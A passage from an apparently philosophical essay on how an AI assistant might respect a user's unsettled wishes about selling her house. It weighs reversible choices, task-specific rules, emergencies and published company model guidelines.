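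Williams answers that Jack is untroubled only because nothing depends on where he puts Herbert. Williams instead returns to Alpha, who is about to enter the Cabinet, which makes it indeterminate whether he will be Omega, the person who comes out. Alpha will receive some luxuries, and someone must do forced labour in return. Alpha must choose whether Omega or a third person, Beta, does the labour. Omega would have to work twice as hard for twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, he should choose Omega, who will at least have enjoyed the luxuries. If he isn't, both are innocent strangers and he should choose Beta, who would suffer less. This is a borderline case too, but tossing a coin seems callous, and Alpha could well lie awake afterwards.

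Williams explains this through mind-making. On this account, Alpha's choice commits him to a judgement about whether he is Omega. Someone else in his position could make the opposite judgement just as groundlessly, and each would have to think the other mistaken. Both must therefore admit that their way of deciding is unreliable, so both will be tempted to reopen the question. They may also be afraid to, since they might find that they had done something wrong.

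The example answers Chang well because it changes the stakes while keeping the case borderline. The explanation is less secure because it depends on mind-making, and someone who picked in despair, with no belief either way, might feel just as bad.

On Chang's view, the decision should be left to Ines because only she can create the reason that would resolve her choice. If Williams is right, whoever decides makes a judgement call without grounds, and nothing in the theory makes Ines's call more accurate than the assistant's. The reason for leaving the decision to her must then be that the house and the life in it are hers. A designer can rely on that reason without settling which theory of hard choices is correct.

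The advice to avoid arbitrary choices where possible also leads Williams to a limited kind of refusal, suspending judgement on indeterminate questions until circumstances force a decision. An assistant could likewise say nothing definite about Ines's wishes while no decision depends on them. This advice no longer helps once the buyer sets a deadline, because a decision is then forced.

### Mixtures that people want to mend

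Some in-between attitudes are faults. Juliet, the professor whose bias against black students affects her marking, may be trying hard to get rid of it. If she asked for help, it would be absurd for an assistant to decline out of respect for her mixed dispositions. The assistant could remind her which students had surprised her last term, or compare the marks she gave essays of similar quality. It could also hide the names on the essays, which would protect her students at once even if it didn't change her.

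A person's wish to be rid of a mixed attitude doesn't show that the mixture is a fault, because the wish she reports comes from one side of it. If Juliet had biased opinions and egalitarian reactions, she might ask for help getting rid of the reactions. The evidence about race and intelligence and the harm to her students together justify helping the actual Juliet, and neither depends on what she wants. No comparable evidence or harm makes it a fault to be torn about a house or ice cream.

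Edelman and colleagues distinguish changes that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. This distinction is useful, but an assistant can also cause the person to approve of a change afterward, so it would be safer to look for endorsement beforehand as well. Juliet wanted to lose her bias before any assistant became involved, but Ines has never asked anyone to make her stop loving her garden.

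Indecision can also cause practical problems. Ines has paid three times to list the house, and she can't sensibly choose between replacing the boiler and leaving it to a buyer. Friends and relatives who keep a weekend free for the move may lose patience. These are good reasons for her to decide, but they don't show that she needs a more definite attitude. She could sign the contract and still have mixed feelings, as many people do when they leave a job or a city. An assistant can therefore prevent most of these problems by helping her make a decision and keep to it, without trying to make her want it wholeheartedly.

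People do ask for help in making up their minds, and an assistant that always answered that it couldn't influence their attitudes would be less useful than a sensible friend. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about health. The assistant establishes that the user cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. The user may have known this already or worked it out during the conversation. Either way, the user would have received worse advice if the assistant had refused to discuss it.

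### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, aims in part to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI also promises not to allow the use of its models to undermine human autonomy. The *Model Spec* warns that an assistant might misunderstand a task. For example, a user who says "clean up my desktop" doesn't expect it to delete all the files. The document therefore says that models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and ask questions where appropriate.

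OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that models acting on a user's behalf should fill in missing details while limiting side effects. They should prefer reversible actions and avoid unpleasant surprises, but balance this against finishing the job quickly and well. Where nobody has stated a preference, they should follow defaults, which OpenAI calls a "best guess" that users can override. OpenAI also thinks that a model can't work out which trade-offs between values to make through intelligence alone, which is close to Armstrong's view. The company updated the Model Spec in August 2026. The summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions changes about teenagers, false premises and the limits of models, along with some smaller edits, but nothing about ambiguous wishes.

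Anthropic asks its Claude models to look for the most plausible interpretation of what someone wants. They should respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", and may voice concerns but should then do as the user asks. They should also consider the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Anthropic accepts reliance on the model that people would endorse on reflection. It also says being unhelpful is never automatically safe, so a model can't assume that refusing is harmless.

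The instructions about ambiguity are most useful when the user knows what she wants but has expressed it badly. If Ines said "deal with the offer", the assistant should ask what she meant. But she could answer clearly on Monday and give the opposite answer on Thursday. There may be no most plausible interpretation of her wishes, and asking again may only produce another answer. The instructions about autonomy and reversible actions are more helpful here, because an assistant can follow them without first finding out what she wants. They tell it to leave the decision about the sale to her and sign nothing in the meantime.

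### Policies between refusing and deciding

An assistant could begin by describing the mixed evidence. It might tell Ines that her statements and her envy suggest that she wants to sell, but that her withdrawals and her relief suggest the opposite. This is accurate and doesn't label her, and seeing the pattern in one place may help her. But the assistant has to mention something last, and ending with the relief may nudge her towards staying. The summary also doesn't help the buyer, who needs an answer and has no right to know about her feelings.

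Another policy is to choose reversible options. The assistant could turn down the offer, since Ines can sell later, or suggest that she let the house for a year and rent a flat. The second idea is attractive because she would find out what living elsewhere is like, though it would cost her money and be a good deal of trouble. Declining is reversible only if other buyers come along. Repeated refusals can also add up to a large decision that nobody discussed with her, even if each one is reasonable. If two fair offers came each year and the assistant declined each one to keep her options open, after ten years it would have turned down 20 offers and she would still be living in the house. An assistant that follows this policy should keep count of the offers it declines and tell her the total.

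The system could also sharpen its description for one task at a time, and say so. Ines might then count as a likely seller for one purpose but not for another.

| Task | Working rule | Result for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding news of local house prices | Include anyone who has listed a house in the past two years | She gets the news |
| Renewing the home insurance | Assume she is staying until she signs a contract of sale | The assistant renews it |
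| Replacing the boiler | Replace it only if the old one is unsafe or has stopped working | She keeps the old one for now |
| Replying to a buyer | Accept only on her explicit instruction | No sale without her |

These rules don't contradict one another, because none of them is a statement about what Ines really wants. The policy suits small tasks, where mistakes do little harm and she can change the rule. It suits the offer itself less well, because an assistant that counted her as a seller "just for this offer" would still sell her house, and telling her about the rule afterwards wouldn't get it back. Small rules can have larger effects too. If a rule the assistant adopted only to sort her mail shows her a weekly message about rising prices, those messages might gradually make her keener to sell.

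Some designers may prefer an assistant that offers considerations without a verdict. It could tell Ines what the roof will cost over the next ten years, how far the nearest flats are from her children, and which of them have a garden. The list won't be neutral, because deciding what to include takes a view of what matters, as Edelman and colleagues pointed out about questions. The policy can also become evasive. If Ines asks whether $500,000 is a fair price, the question has an answer and the assistant should give it. If she asks what it would do in her place, it could say which considerations seem most important to it and that someone else could reasonably weigh them differently. That may be more honest than influencing her through a list that appears balanced.

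Finally, the assistant could try to settle her attitude only when she asks it to. It would then need to understand what she is asking for. "Help me decide by Friday" doesn't mean "make me want to leave", and she may want help keeping to a decision without wanting her feelings changed. Her request can also be as unsettled as her attitude. She might ask on Monday for help letting go of the house, and on Thursday tell the assistant to stop.

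One precaution is to wait until Ines has made the same request in different moods. A commenter on Armstrong's essay mentions a legend that the ancient Sumerians reconsidered sober decisions while drunk and drunken decisions while sober, and carried out only those they approved in both states. The assistant could likewise ask Ines once after she visits a neighbour's new flat and once after an evening in the garden. This would protect her from acting on a passing mood. But if her answers keep differing, she will stay in the house by default.

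### Emergencies and silence

All these policies assume that there is time and that Ines can answer. But in many emergencies, the right response doesn't depend on her unsettled attitude. If a storm tears off part of the roof, the assistant should pay someone to cover the hole, because she would want that whether she sells or stays. A full repair is harder to justify if a buyer plans to knock the house down, but that decision can wait until the storm is over.

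Suppose instead that Ines is unconscious in hospital and the offer expires on Friday. The assistant can't report the mixture to her, give her considerations to weigh or wait for her to make a request. It could tell her children what it knows, but they may disagree, and some of them may hope to inherit the house. If she can pay her bills, the assistant should let the offer expire. She may lose a good price, but the assistant won't have sold her home before it was settled whether she wanted to sell.

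If the cost of her care is about to exhaust her savings, someone with legal authority to act for her should consider mainly what she needs, rather than what she wants. If no such person can act before Friday, and losing the sale would mean losing her care, refusing to act on either reading could do her serious harm. An assistant with the authority to sell might then be right to do so. It should record that it acted because of her needs and the deadline, not that she had wanted to sell.

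Ines could prepare for this by leaving instructions while she is well. They would carry more authority than any guess by the assistant, because she would have made the decision herself. But she might write them just after visiting a neighbour's new flat, and her mood that day would then determine a decision she couldn't reverse. The assistant could reduce this risk by asking her to confirm them some months later. If she kept changing them, it would have to follow the latest version or none, and she should choose which while she can still answer.
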